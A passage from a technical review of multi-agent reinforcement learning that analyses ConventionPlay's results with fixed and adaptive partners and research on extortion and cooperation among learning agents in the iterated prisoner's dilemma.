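TBS should make an agent better at following a partner, but it has no obvious way to learn to steer one. It begins each episode with a randomly chosen specialist because it hasn't yet observed the partner. An adaptive partner that waits for a lead may follow that specialist. The partner then appears to fit the specialist's group, so nothing prompts the selector to switch, even if the partner knows a better convention. To steer, the selector would have to choose specialists partly for what the partner's reaction would reveal. A single recurrent policy trained with a mixed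 population can learn to steer, provided it doesn't get stuck on a compromise first.

### Why the partners stay frozen

The adaptive partners stay frozen while the agent trains because their capability sets are limited only if they stop learning. If a partner that knows B and C kept learning with an agent that prefers A, it would probably learn A as well. Eventually every partner might know the best convention, and the agent would no longer need to find out what its partner can do.

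Agents that learn together can also develop private signals, like the handshakes described earlier, and then fail with partners that don't know those signals. Training with a frozen partner guards against this because the partner can't learn new signals from the agent. Cui and colleagues' hierarchy has a similar safeguard. All its levels train at once, but the lower levels never train with the higher ones.

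Biswas and colleagues try to turn this idea into a theorem. They call two policies a joint solution if each is a best response to the other. A signalling convention is a joint solution that relies on an arbitrary protocol irrelevant to the task and is incompatible with every other joint solution. According to the theorem, training level by level never produces a policy from a signalling convention, given three assumptions:

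- The level-0 policies are hand-written and contain no signalling conventions.
- Each higher-level agent maximises its average return over at least two policies from the level below, and there is some single policy that forms a joint solution with all of them.
- The lower-level policies stay frozen while the agent trains.

For the proof, let $V_j(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ with partner $j$, and $V_j^*$ the best possible return with that partner. Then

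$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} V_j(\pi) \le \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} V_j^*$$

The two sides are equal only if $\pi$ is a best response to every partner. Such a policy exists under the second assumption, so any policy with the highest average must be a best response to every partner. Biswas and colleagues conclude that this policy forms a joint solution with each partner. Those partners use no signalling convention, and a policy from a signalling convention would be incompatible with them, so the agent can't have learned such a policy. The same argument applies to the next level.

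The argument depends mainly on the assumption that one policy can be a perfect response to every partner, which fails even in a very simple case. Suppose one partner always plays A, another always plays B, and matching either earns 1 point a round for 20 rounds. An agent that knew its partner could earn 20 points with either. An agent that doesn't know has to guess in the first round, so its best possible average across the two is 19.5. Sriraman and colleagues accept this loss as a normal part of adapting to an unfamiliar partner.

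The assumption is more plausible in the kitchen, where an agent can watch its partner for a few steps and still finish the dish. The theorem uses undiscounted total reward, so a short wait needn't lower the total. In Biswas and colleagues' foraging game, however, every step subtracts 0.1 points, so an agent that has to wait or change direction can't score as high as one that knew its partner from the start.

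The theorem also can't cover conventions that differ in value, which is where steering to a better convention matters most. If one policy forms a joint solution with every partner, each partner must be a best response to that policy, so they must all earn the same return with it. A partner that always plays a 2-point convention and one that always plays a 10-point convention can't both meet this condition. The theorem doesn't cover *ConventionPlay* with equal payoffs either, because the fixed partners there come from self-play and aren't hand-written.

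The simpler argument for freezing the partners is that an agent can't teach a private signal to a partner that has stopped learning. This is true whether or not a perfect response exists, so the argument doesn't depend on the theorem. But the agent can still come to rely on frozen partners' accidental habits, such as a pause that reveals which recipe they will make, so it still needs variety in training and a test with unfamiliar partners.

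Biswas and colleagues compared level-by-level training with co-training, in which both agents update their policies at the same time. The co-trained agents succeeded in 100% of episodes with their training partners and 18.75% with unseen ones, a drop of about 81 percentage points. For six methods that train agents with frozen adaptive partners, the drop was 5 to 28 points (13.5 for *NestRL*).

Private signals may explain only part of this difference. Biswas and colleagues also paired nine co-trained agents from separate runs with each other. If these pairings supplied the unseen partners, many failures could have come from two agents sticking to different recipes. The unseen partners for the other six methods could all make every recipe and had learned to follow a teammate's lead. Those methods also trained with ten partners, which would discourage reliance on any one partner's habits even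 without freezing.

Co-trained agents often failed together even when they had settled on the same recipe, which is the better evidence for private signals. To measure how much freezing the partners contributes, researchers would need to train two agents with ten partners each, freeze only one agent's partners while the other's keep learning, and test both agents with the same unfamiliar partners.

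## Results with fixed and adaptive partners together: ConventionPlay

In the October 2026 version of *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman and colleagues trained agents in three simulated tasks and tested them with partners none of them had encountered. When conventions differed in value, the ConventionPlay agent scored higher than every alternative with adaptive partners and usually lost little with fixed partners. However, part of its advantage came from breaking deadlocks rather than from steering partners to better conventions.

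### The tasks

The simplest task is the matching game, which lasts 20 rounds and has eight actions. Two agents earn points in a round only if they choose the same action, so each action is a convention.

In the landmark task, Point Mass Rendezvous, two agents move around a flat area and try to meet at one of six landmarks. Each agent knows its own position and its distance from every landmark, but it sees only the velocity of its partner, so it has to infer where the partner is going from the direction of travel. The agents learn a landmark's reward only by meeting there, so they have to commit to one before they see any reward.

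Task-Relay is closer to a real job. Two agents build one object by welding, riveting, annealing, tempering or bonding it. Only one agent can hold the object at a time, and only the holder can apply a tool. Changing tools takes time, so a good team has one agent prepare the next tool while the other works. The agents can recover from a wrong choice by abandoning a half-finished object and starting again from the raw material, but they lose the work already done on it.

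Sriraman and colleagues ran each task with three sets of payoffs: all conventions worth the same, some worth more than others, and every convention worth a different amount.

### Test partners and competing agents

Each agent played with three groups of test partners. The first group is fixed partners, which cover every convention equally. The second is sampled adaptive partners, which are networks trained with random sets of these fixed partners, much as *ConventionPlay* trains its own adaptive partners. The third is the hand-written adaptive partners described earlier, such as the stubborn tit-for-tat player.

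The matching game had 50 sampled partners, the landmark task had 12 and Task-Relay had 10. Task-Relay's five manufacturing methods form ten pairs, so if sampling started with the smallest capability sets, as it did in training, every sampled partner in that task had a capability set of exactly two methods.

The sampled partners resemble the ones *ConventionPlay* trains with, which gives it an advantage over the other agents. The hand-written partners are therefore a better test of whether its skills carry over to other kinds of partners.

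Seven other agents took the same tests. One came from Fictitious Co-Play, and two came from SyKLRBR, the hierarchy method of Cui and colleagues, one with two levels and one with five. Another came from MEP and another from LIPO, both of which train fixed partners to be different. The last two used CoMeDi's fixed partners. One followed the published method, which combines self-play with imitation of those partners. The other was a best response to them and had the same kind of memory as *ConventionPlay*.

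Fictitious Co-Play and SyKLRBR trained with as many fixed partners as *ConventionPlay*, but MEP, LIPO and CoMeDi had at most half as many (20 in the matching game, 12 in the landmark task and no more than 10 in Task-Relay). Some of their low scores may reflect these smaller populations.

### Two ways to score a team

A low return can mean that the agent played badly or that its partner only knew a poor convention. Sriraman and colleagues therefore report two numbers. Normalised return puts the team's return on a scale from the lowest possible in the task (0%) to the highest (100%). Coordination efficiency compares it with $J^*(\pi')$, the best return obtainable with that particular partner:

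$$\eta(\pi, \pi') = \frac{J(\pi, \pi')}{J^*(\pi')}$$

Sriraman and colleagues estimate $J^*$ from the partner's self-play return if the partner is fixed, and from its best result with the conventions in its capability set if it is adaptive.

In the earlier worked example, an agent that probes a fixed partner for three rounds earns 6.8 points. The most it could have earned with that partner is 8, while the best convention is worth 20. Its normalised return is 6.8/20, or 34%, but its efficiency is 6.8/8, or 85%. Suppose the partner also knows a convention worth 0.7 per round. An agent that simply follows the partner earns 8 points, a higher normalised return of 40%, but its efficiency is only 8/14, or 57%, because it never found the better convention.

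*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar ratio because average returns give more weight to partners capable of high scores. The best possible return is difficult to estimate. *JaxAHT* found that training an agent from scratch with one partner often underestimates it, which makes efficiency look too high. This shouldn't matter in the matching game, where the best return is easy to work out, but it could affect Task-Relay, where the fixed test partners are trained networks.

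### Results when every convention has a different value

The table compares the version of *ConventionPlay* that sorts conventions by spectral clustering with the best competing agent in each test. Returns are normalised and averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Test partners | *ConventionPlay* | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | Fixed | 36.6 | 37.4 (Fictitious Co-Play) |
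| Matching game | Sampled adaptive | 52.6 | 48.1 (CoMeDi with imitation) |
| Matching game | Hand-written adaptive | 17.2 | 15.9 (two-level SyKLRBR) |
| Landmark task | Fixed | 60.6 | 56.5 (Fictitious Co-Play) |
| Landmark task | Sampled adaptive | 66.1 | 53.7 (Fictitious Co-Play) |
| Landmark task | Hand-written adaptive | 36.6 | 27.9 (Fictitious Co-Play) |
| Task-Relay | Fixed | 44.7 | 44.3 (five-level SyKLRBR) |
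| Task-Relay | Sampled adaptive | 53.7 | 14.5 (Fictitious Co-Play) |
| Task-Relay | Hand-written adaptive | 58.6 | 24.8 (Fictitious Co-Play) |

The scores look low partly because many partners can't score any higher. In the matching game, even a perfect agent would average only about 39 with the fixed partners.

With fixed partners, the loss in the matching game is small but consistent across runs. The apparent gain in the landmark task is less certain, because the standard deviation of the Fictitious Co-Play agent's return was 6.2 points. The two scores in Task-Relay are effectively equal.

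With sampled adaptive partners, the gains in the matching game and the landmark task are large compared with the differences between runs. In Task-Relay, the Fictitious Co-Play agent averaged 14.5 with a standard deviation of 23.6. Four runs scoring about 4 and one scoring about 56 would produce those numbers. Its training can therefore succeed occasionally, and the 39-point gap mostly reflects how rarely it does.

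With hand-written partners in the matching game, *ConventionPlay* reached 51% efficiency and Fictitious Co-Play 49%, a difference of only 1.3 points before rounding. *ConventionPlay* reached 81% with sampled partners, and Sriraman and colleagues don't examine why it did so much worse with hand-written ones. The hand-written partners never switch back, but the partners it trained with could probably be led out of a bad switch, so the agent had little reason to learn to be careful.

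### One agent for both kinds of partner

The agent that did best with one group of partners often did badly with another. A developer who doesn't know which kind of partner to expect has to choose a single agent, so it is worth following the same agents across both groups. These are the returns in the matching game when every convention has a different value:

| Agent | Fixed partners | Sampled adaptive partners | Average |
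|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 37.4 | 24.0 | 30.7 |
| SyKLRBR (two levels) | 37.4 | 24.0 | 30.7 |
| MEP | 30.3 | 46.3 | 38.3 |
| CoMeDi with imitation | 29.0 | 48.1 | 38.6 |
| *ConventionPlay* | 36.6 | 52.6 | 44.6 |

Fictitious Co-Play and SyKLRBR were excellent with fixed partners and poor with adaptive ones, while MEP and CoMeDi showed the reverse pattern. It would explain MEP and CoMeDi's scores if they often insisted on a valuable convention, which works only with partners that can follow it. *ConventionPlay* came within a point of the best score with fixed partners and had the highest score with adaptive ones. This is better evidence for the mixed population than any single row of the first table, because the mix is meant to teach one agent both skills.

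### What probing costs

The results with fixed partners in the matching game also show how much probing lowers efficiency. An agent that guesses the first action and then copies its partner has a one-in-eight chance of matching in the first round and matches in the other 19, so its expected efficiency is 19.125/20, or 95.6%. With equal payoffs, LIPO scored 95.6%, and Fictitious Co-Play and both versions of SyKLRBR scored within half a percentage point of that, so all four had almost nothing left to learn about following a fixed partner.

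When every convention has a different value, Fictitious Co-Play still reached 95% efficiency, while *ConventionPlay* fell to 86%, equivalent to missing about 2.8 of the 20 rounds. Yet *ConventionPlay*'s normalised return was only 0.9 points lower than Fictitious Co-Play's, probably because it wasted most of those rounds with partners whose conventions have low values, where a failed probe loses few points.

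Return is more useful than efficiency to someone who wants the highest total output across many partners, but efficiency shows that a partner limited to a poor convention gets a noticeably worse teammate.

Sriraman and colleagues also recorded how long agents kept trying other actions with a fixed partner that always played the least valuable one. Most of the competing agents settled on the partner's action within one to three steps, while *ConventionPlay* took three to six. An agent has the most to gain from trying other actions with this partner, since every other convention would be an improvement, so *ConventionPlay* should stop sooner with partners that already play a good one.

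Sriraman and colleagues also varied how long partners adapted. In the matching game, they let the sampled adaptive partners play normally for a set number of steps, then made them repeat their last action for the rest of the episode. When partners stopped adapting early, *ConventionPlay* did slightly worse than the leading alternatives, as it did with fixed partners. The longer partners kept adapting, the further ahead it moved.

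This is some of the best evidence that *ConventionPlay* benefits from its partners' responses, because the agents and partners stay the same and only the time available for influence changes. It doesn't show whether a partner's response led the team to a better convention or just got the two agents to match at all.

### Deadlocks

Two adaptive agents have trouble coordinating when both have learned to follow. In Task-Relay, each may repeat actions that don't commit it to a manufacturing method while it waits for the other to choose one. Sriraman and colleagues attribute the very low scores in Task-Relay to this. With the hand-written partners, which never choose a method themselves, five-level SyKLRBR had a return of exactly zero in every run when some methods were worth more than others.

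An agent that starts any job will do much better than one that waits, even if it never finds out which jobs its partner can do. *ConventionPlay*'s 39-point lead with sampled partners therefore overstates how much better it is at steering. Counting the episodes in which the team finished an object, and comparing the value of those objects, would separate skill at steering from skill at starting a job.

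Steering has no value in the tests with equal payoffs. With sampled partners in Task-Relay, five of the seven competing agents scored below 20, even though any of the five methods would have earned full marks. *ConventionPlay* scored 83.2 and Fictitious Co-Play scored 82.7, so an agent can learn to avoid the deadlock without training with adaptive partners. Practising with the untrained partners in its population may have taught the Fictitious Co-Play agent to make the first move.

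Deadlocks probably also explain *ConventionPlay*'s lead with sampled partners in the matching game with equal payoffs. That lead disappeared with the hand-written partners, which hold one action until they see their alternative. *ConventionPlay* scored 93.0 with them, and the best alternative scored 94.1. A follower can easily coordinate with a partner that keeps playing one action. *ConventionPlay* gained only when the partners had been trained to follow, which suggests it was breaking deadlocks.

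### How well the summary fits the numbers

Sriraman and colleagues summarise their results in three parts. *ConventionPlay* is on par with other methods when conventions pay the same. When they pay differently, it gains 10–50% with adaptive partners and loses 0–5% with fixed ones. This table gives its lead over the best alternative, in points of normalised return, for the two payoff variants not shown earlier:

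| Task | Test partners | Equal payoffs | Some conventions worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | Fixed | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Matching game | Sampled adaptive | +13.5 | +3.4 |
| Matching game | Hand-written adaptive | −1.1 | +1.8 |
| Landmark task | Fixed | −6.5 | −0.2 |
| Landmark task | Sampled adaptive | −1.0 | +9.7 |
| Landmark task | Hand-written adaptive | −3.6 | +6.5 |
| Task-Relay | Fixed | −6.9 | −7.0 |
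| Task-Relay | Sampled adaptive | +0.5 | +21.4 |
| Task-Relay | Hand-written adaptive | −6.1 | +28.5 |

The direction of the claim about adaptive partners holds up well. With unequal payoffs, *ConventionPlay* beat all seven competitors in all 12 tests with adaptive partners. The gains varied much more widely than 10–50%. In the matching game, the gain over the best alternative was 1.3 to 4.5 points, or 6–9%. In Task-Relay with fully different payoffs and sampled partners, *ConventionPlay* scored more than three times as much as the best alternative.

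The claim about fixed partners holds in five of the six tests with unequal payoffs. The exception is Task-Relay when some methods are worth more, where *ConventionPlay* lost 7.0 points. The standard deviation across its runs in that test was 6.2, compared with 0.8 for the best alternative, so five runs are too few to estimate the size of the loss precisely.

The claim of parity when payoffs are equal is the least accurate part. *ConventionPlay* gained 13.5 points in one test and lost more than 6 in three others. According to the paper, these settings pose little challenge because any shared convention is equally good, but that is hard to reconcile with the deadlocks in Task-Relay.

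Some of the small losses may come from the comparison itself. The best alternative is the highest of seven averages, so an agent that was just as good as the others would usually come out slightly behind. This is less likely to explain a loss of 6 or 7 points. The mixed population may teach the agent to insist on its own choice, which helps with partners that wait but hurts with partners that never switch. The agent also gets less practice with fixed partners, since it spends some training episodes with adaptive ones.

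*ConventionPlay* also depended heavily on how it sorted its policies into conventions. In Task-Relay, when every method had a different value, replacing spectral clustering with matrix factorisation lowered its return with sampled partners from 53.7 to 32.4 and raised the standard deviation from 8.0 to 20.7. In the same test in the matching game, the two versions were about a point apart. Task-Relay's returns may be harder to sort cleanly, and sorting mistakes give the adaptive partners the wrong capability sets.

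### The April version and play between copies

Sriraman and colleagues presented the April version at a workshop on adaptive and learning agents in May 2026. It had only the matching game and the landmark task, three competing agents, and three training runs for each. It also built its adaptive partners the older way, by capping the value of the conventions they practised. The results include a test that the October version left out, in which each agent plays with a copy of itself. These are the efficiencies in the matching game with unequal payoffs:

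| Agent | Fixed partners | Adaptive partners | A copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to fixed partners | 47.8 | 65.4 | 70.6 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 47.3 | 64.4 | 79.3 |
| SyKLRBR | 41.7 | 59.1 | 91.7 |
| *ConventionPlay* | 59.7 | 75.2 | 60.4 |

*ConventionPlay*'s lead with fixed partners is surprising, because probing should hurt performance with partners that never switch. The competing agents were evidently poor followers here. In October, similar agents reached 93–95% efficiency with fixed partners in the matching game, and *ConventionPlay* fell behind them. Self-play in April may have rarely found the harder conventions, so agents were tested with partners whose actions they had barely practised. An agent used to trying several actions might find the right one by searching. The October result fits the theory better and is safer to rely on.

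The low score with copies is more worrying. Sriraman and colleagues don't show what happened in these games, so the score could mean either that the copies kept choosing different actions or that they quickly matched on a convention worth about 60% of the best one.

With equal payoffs, *ConventionPlay* agents paired with their own copies scored 83%, slightly above Fictitious Co-Play and below SyKLRBR's 90%. So they can coordinate reasonably well when there is no better convention to look for. In the landmark task, all four agents scored above 97% with their own copies when payoffs were equal, but only 49–65% when payoffs were unequal. Coordination seems to get harder when both agents' payoffs depend on which convention they settle on.

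Adding copies of the final agent to the population and training a new agent with them might help, but this would require another level of training.

Other researchers treat this kind of pairing as a central test. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write ordinary computer programs to play cooperative games. Each model received a description of the game, tested its program by pairing it with itself, and revised the code. The researchers then paired programs from separate runs, which had never played together.

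Two kitchens in Chirra and colleagues' version of Overcooked require players to form a convention during the game. In these kitchens, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 172 and 218 points when paired with programs from other runs, compared with 6 and 23 for Fictitious Co-Play. The researchers take this as evidence that the programs can adapt to each other, which *ConventionPlay* has trouble doing in the matching game.

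However, programs written by the same model probably share many assumptions about how to play, which makes them easier to coordinate with than unfamiliar partners. Chirra and colleagues found that programs written by models from different developers were also compatible. They did not test *ConventionPlay*, and their Overcooked results don't show what the programs would do with a partner stuck on a poor convention.

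### Missing comparisons

The October experiments don't include an agent trained only with *ConventionPlay*'s adaptive partners, so they can't show that the fixed partners are necessary. The fixed partners are meant to teach the agent when to stop probing. Training an agent without them, then testing it with fixed partners that follow poor conventions, would check this directly. If the fixed partners do teach this, the agent trained without them should probe for much longer than six steps.

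The comparison also lacks an agent trained with exactly the same fixed partners and no adaptive ones. Fictitious Co-Play comes close, but it adds partners saved earlier in training, which seem to have helped in Task-Relay. The tests with different numbers of adaptive partners suggest adding them helps, but only up to a point.

SyKLRBR's adaptive partners train with every convention, so its results help show whether limited capability sets matter. In the matching game with fully different payoffs, two-level SyKLRBR scored 24.0 with sampled partners, no better than Fictitious Co-Play and less than half of *ConventionPlay*'s 52.6. Adaptive partners therefore appear to teach an agent to steer only if they are limited to some of the conventions.

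But the two agents may also have met adaptive partners at very different rates. The original SyKLRBR favoured its top two levels, but Sriraman and colleagues describe equal weights. If they added one adaptive policy to 40 fixed ones and sampled all 41 equally often, only 2.4% of episodes would have an adaptive partner. The agent would have good reason to follow every partner, whatever the adaptive one knew. Sriraman and colleagues don't report the actual share of episodes with an adaptive partner. Training both agents with the same number of adaptive partners would show how much the capability sets contribute.

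The methods also used different amounts of training. Every adaptive partner in *ConventionPlay* trains for as many steps as the final agent, so a population of 20 requires 21 such training runs, while Fictitious Co-Play needs one. Sriraman and colleagues don't test whether the competing methods would perform as well as ConventionPlay if given the same computing time for larger populations or longer training.

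All of these tests use two agents, five to eight conventions, and simulated partners. Sriraman and colleagues list the small number of conventions as a limitation. Trying eight actions in eight rounds is manageable, but an agent would need some other way to choose what to try if there were hundreds of possibilities or each attempt took several minutes.

The experiments also didn't include people. Chirra and colleagues warn that varied, unfamiliar test partners don't necessarily represent the partners an agent will meet in practice. *ZSC-Eval*, by Wang and colleagues, measured how much this can matter by ranking five training methods in Overcooked, first by how well the agents played with people and then by how well they played with several kinds of artificial partner. When the artificial partners came from self-play, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.70 in one kitchen and only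 0.10 in another. Partners trained to favour particular behaviours, and chosen because they called for different responses, gave correlations of 0.90 and 1.00.

Five methods are too few to estimate correlations precisely, but the ranking clearly can change. *ConventionPlay* might do better with people if they recognise a better idea more quickly than its simulated partners do. It might also do worse, because a person who sees three to six mismatched actions in a row may decide that the agent is broken and stop paying attention to it.

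## Mixed populations when the players' interests conflict

In ad hoc teamwork, partners share one reward, so an agent that steers its partner to a better convention helps them both. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on a comparable mixture in a game where each player has its own reward. They also repeated the training without the fixed players, a test that *ConventionPlay* lacks.

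### The game and the population

The game is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table lists the agent's points first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Agent defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

In any round, defecting earns the agent 1 point more than cooperating. But two players who defect for all 100 rounds earn nothing, while two who cooperate earn 100 points each. The agent benefits from cooperating only if doing so makes the other player more likely to cooperate later.

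A learning agent plays half of its episodes with another learning agent and half with a fixed strategy. Five random probabilities define each fixed strategy: the chance that it cooperates in the first round, and the chance that it cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A fixed strategy can react to the agent, but its probabilities never change. The agent is not told what kind of opponent it faces and has to infer this from the history of play.

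Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. A2C is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In predictive policy improvement (PPI), a network learns to predict the whole course of a game, including the agent's own moves. The agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds after each possible action, then favours the action with the better predicted outcome. With both methods, the learning agents ended up cooperating with each other.

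### Varied opponents teach the agent to adapt

Weis and colleagues explain this result in three steps, and ran a separate experiment for each. The first step is that fixed opponents call for different responses. Suppose an opponent considers only the agent's last move, and cooperates with probability $p$ if the agent cooperated and $q$ if it defected. Cooperating costs the agent 1 point now and raises its chance of receiving 2 points in the next round by $p - q$. It is therefore worthwhile when

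$$2(p - q) > 1.$$

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) derive the general form of this condition in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*. Tit-for-tat, which copies the agent's last move, has $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, so the agent should cooperate with it. If $p$ and $q$ are drawn at random, only one opponent in eight meets the condition, and the agent should defect against the rest. A population of unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors wouldn't teach the agent to tell opponents apart, because defecting is the best response to both.

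To check that the full range of fixed strategies teaches this, Weis and colleagues trained agents against only fixed strategies, then tested them against particular ones. The agents moved to the best response during the episode.

### An adaptive agent is open to extortion

The second step is that another player can take advantage of this adaptability. An extortionate strategy makes cooperation the other player's best reply but keeps most of the benefit. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* credits Press and Dyson with discovering that a player who remembers only the previous round can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. In this game, where mutual defection is worth 0, an extorter can ensure that

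$$s_{\text{extorter}} = \chi\, s_{\text{other}}, \qquad \chi > 1,$$

where $s$ is a player's average payoff per round in a long game. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, give a formula for such strategies. For $\chi = 3$, one solution is to cooperate with probability 5/7 after the other player cooperates and never after it defects.

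If the other player always cooperates, it earns about 0.43 points a round and the extorter earns 1.29. If it always defects, both earn nothing in the long run. A player that looks for its best response will therefore cooperate, even though the extorter earns three times as much. The extorter's strategy works only against opponents that are willing to cooperate.

Weis and colleagues froze an agent from the first experiment and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, averaging about 0.9 points a round with PPI and 1.25 with A2C. Two cooperators would have earned 1 point each, so the PPI agent did much better than under mutual defection but slightly worse than under full cooperation. The A2C agent played irregularly, and Weis and colleagues suspect that it had found a complicated way to exploit that particular network.

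An agent can steer the low-regret partners described earlier by committing to one strategy, and *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) shows that this also works when interests conflict. The agent can choose the strategy that draws the response most favorable to itself. Some low-regret learners can be manipulated further, but not those with a stronger guarantee against regret.

### Two extorters push each other to cooperate

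Third, if two extorters meet and both use the strategy from the example, they soon defect in the same round, and neither cooperates again. But each now has an opponent with $p - q = 5/7$, so an extra act of cooperation loses a player 1 point and gains them 1.43 on average. Both players therefore have a reason to learn to cooperate more.

Weis and colleagues took agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. The agents pushed each other towards cooperation within an episode, and the weight updates then carried this change into later episodes. Agents trained with PPI ended up cooperating. Those trained with A2C moved towards cooperation at first, but some runs later collapsed into mutual defection.

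The A2C agents trained on the full mixture did settle on cooperation. One possible reason for the difference is that the third experiment had no fixed opponents, so the agents no longer had to practise adapting. The agents' behaviour early in the full training fits the proposed mechanism. Learning agents began an episode by trying to extort each other and then cooperated more, but they mostly defected against fixed opponents that didn't resemble tit-for-tat.

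### Removing the fixed opponents, or naming them

Weis and colleagues then changed the training in two ways. In one version, each agent trained only with another learning agent. In the other, the agent trained with the usual mixture but received its opponent's identity before the first round. This was given as the probabilities that define the strategy for a fixed opponent, and as a row of zeros for a learning agent. Both versions ended in mutual defection with both A2C and PPI.

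The first result shows that the fixed opponents mattered, though the evidence is cleaner for A2C than for PPI. PPI agents normally begin by training on 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed opponents, they also replaced these games with games of random moves, so the PPI agents lost two sources of training at once.

The second result shows that having fixed opponents in the population isn't enough. Weis and colleagues conclude that the agent must also infer its opponent's strategy from play. But the label also lets the agent learn one behaviour for fixed opponents and a separate one for learners. It could then defect against every learner without doing worse against the fixed strategies. To separate these explanations, researchers could reveal only whether the opponent is fixed. The agent would still have to work out which fixed strategy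 it faced, but could treat learners separately.

*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) also found that information about identity hindered cooperation, in a setting where agents choose their partners, but it gives a different explanation. A defector only has to learn how to exploit the partner it selects, while a cooperator has to learn to retaliate against every defector that might exploit it.

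The removal test supports the idea that training with varied fixed players makes learning agents adaptive. That use of fixed players is closer to how *ConventionPlay* produces its level 1 partners than to teaching an agent when to stop probing. The test doesn't establish that an agent training with partners that are already adaptive also needs fixed ones.

### Where the claim about heterogeneity comes from

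Meulemans and colleagues had already argued that cooperation between self-interested learners requires a mixed group, but their group contained no fixed strategies. It consisted of naive learners, which update their policies after every batch of episodes, and learning-aware agents, which see many episodes in a row and are trained to maximise their total reward across all of them. A learning-aware agent can therefore discover that its current actions change how a naive learner will play later.

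Meulemans and colleagues first studied simple policies whose payoffs they could calculate exactly. Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, even when they started out defecting. When two extorters then trained against each other, they learned to cooperate. A group with both kinds of learner also learned to cooperate, while a group of only learning-aware agents kept defecting.

Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium when the population includes naive learners, because a defector can gain by sometimes cooperating with them. If a naive learner cooperates and the agent sometimes rewards it by cooperating in the next round, the learner will cooperate more in future. In a group of only learning-aware agents, no agent updates quickly enough for the others to see this effect.

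The same pattern appeared with neural networks when three-quarters of each learning-aware agent's opponents were naive. However, agents using the update rule from M-FOS, the earlier shaping method, ended up defecting with the same mixture and network type, so the mixture was not sufficient by itself.

Two LOLA agents can learn to cooperate without any naive learners in the population, but Meulemans and colleagues point out that each agent simulates a naive learner as part of its calculation. The simulated learner starts as a copy of the opponent. After only a few learning steps it still resembles the opponent, so the agent has reasons both to extort and to cooperate. When Meulemans and colleagues increased the number of steps to 20, the agents tried to extort each other and earned little.

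Weis and colleagues simplified this arrangement. Their agents adapt within an episode, as naive learners do between episodes, while the agents' weights change slowly over many episodes. The same agent can therefore both give in to extortion and learn to extort.

### A failed replication and other objections

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tried to reproduce the neural-network results of Meulemans and colleagues. No code had been released, so they rebuilt the method. Their version extorted naive learners but did not reproduce cooperation in the mixed group, scoring 0.035 on a measure for which they had set a pass mark of 0.5.

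The reconstruction may be at fault, and the failure doesn't affect the results that Meulemans and colleagues calculated exactly. Lee and colleagues also failed to reproduce published results for two other opponent-shaping methods, which suggests this kind of training is sensitive to details. Nobody seems to have independently repeated the experiments of Weis and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the earlier paper.

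Lee and colleagues also trained a version of their method entirely in self-play, and it reached full cooperation within about ten matches. The training rewarded each copy with the average of their two payoffs, so neither could gain at the other's expense. The result therefore doesn't contradict the claim that a mixture is necessary when the players' interests conflict.

A stronger challenge comes from Wolfe and Plotkin, who got selfish learners to cooperate by varying how fast they learned. They simulated 2,500 players, each of which repeatedly adjusted its strategy in the direction that most improved its own payoff. When all the players learned at the same rate, they ended up always defecting. When the rates varied, the players settled on generous tit-for-tat, which rewards cooperation and forgives some defections. The slow learners were still reciprocating cooperation when the others had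 stopped forgiving defection, and this made cooperation profitable again. Different learning rates can therefore help without any fixed strategies or extortion, although a very slow learner is nearly fixed for much of the process.

Adaptation on both sides can also destroy cooperation. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026), agents estimate each other's intentions in a game where they sometimes take actions they did not intend. An accidental defection can lead one agent to retaliate, which makes the other suspicious, until both are hostile. Play against a fixed tit-for-tat strategy stays stable because tit-for-tat has no beliefs to revise. The game Weis and colleagues used has no such accidents.

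They suggest that their findings could extend to language models, which also adapt to what they have seen in a conversation. That would require the models to give in to extortion, since an extorter gains nothing from an opponent that refuses. *SODE* (2026) found that reasoning models facing an extortionate opponent mostly ended up near mutual defection, while the results for models trained mainly to follow instructions were more varied.

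### Differences from teamwork

The second experiment by Weis and colleagues is closest to *ConventionPlay*, because one agent trains against an adaptive player with frozen weights. In the third experiment and the full mixture, both players keep learning, and cooperation depends on each agent changing the other's weights over many episodes. This can't happen when the adaptive partners' weights are frozen.

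Separate rewards also change how an agent learns to use its influence. In the extortion example, the two players together earn 1.71 points a round, compared with 2 if both cooperated. An agent rewarded for the shared total would therefore have no reason to extort its partner, but an agent with its own reward gains 0.29 points a round by doing so.

The player being steered may do worse than if nobody had cooperated. In a tournament run by Lee and colleagues, each player received 3 points a round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Their trained agent averaged 3.96 against a naive learner, which averaged 0.90. The agent kept changing its policy in ways that taught the learner to cooperate, and then mostly defected.

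People can be steered in this way too. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate program outscored a generous one, and more than half of the extorters averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them.
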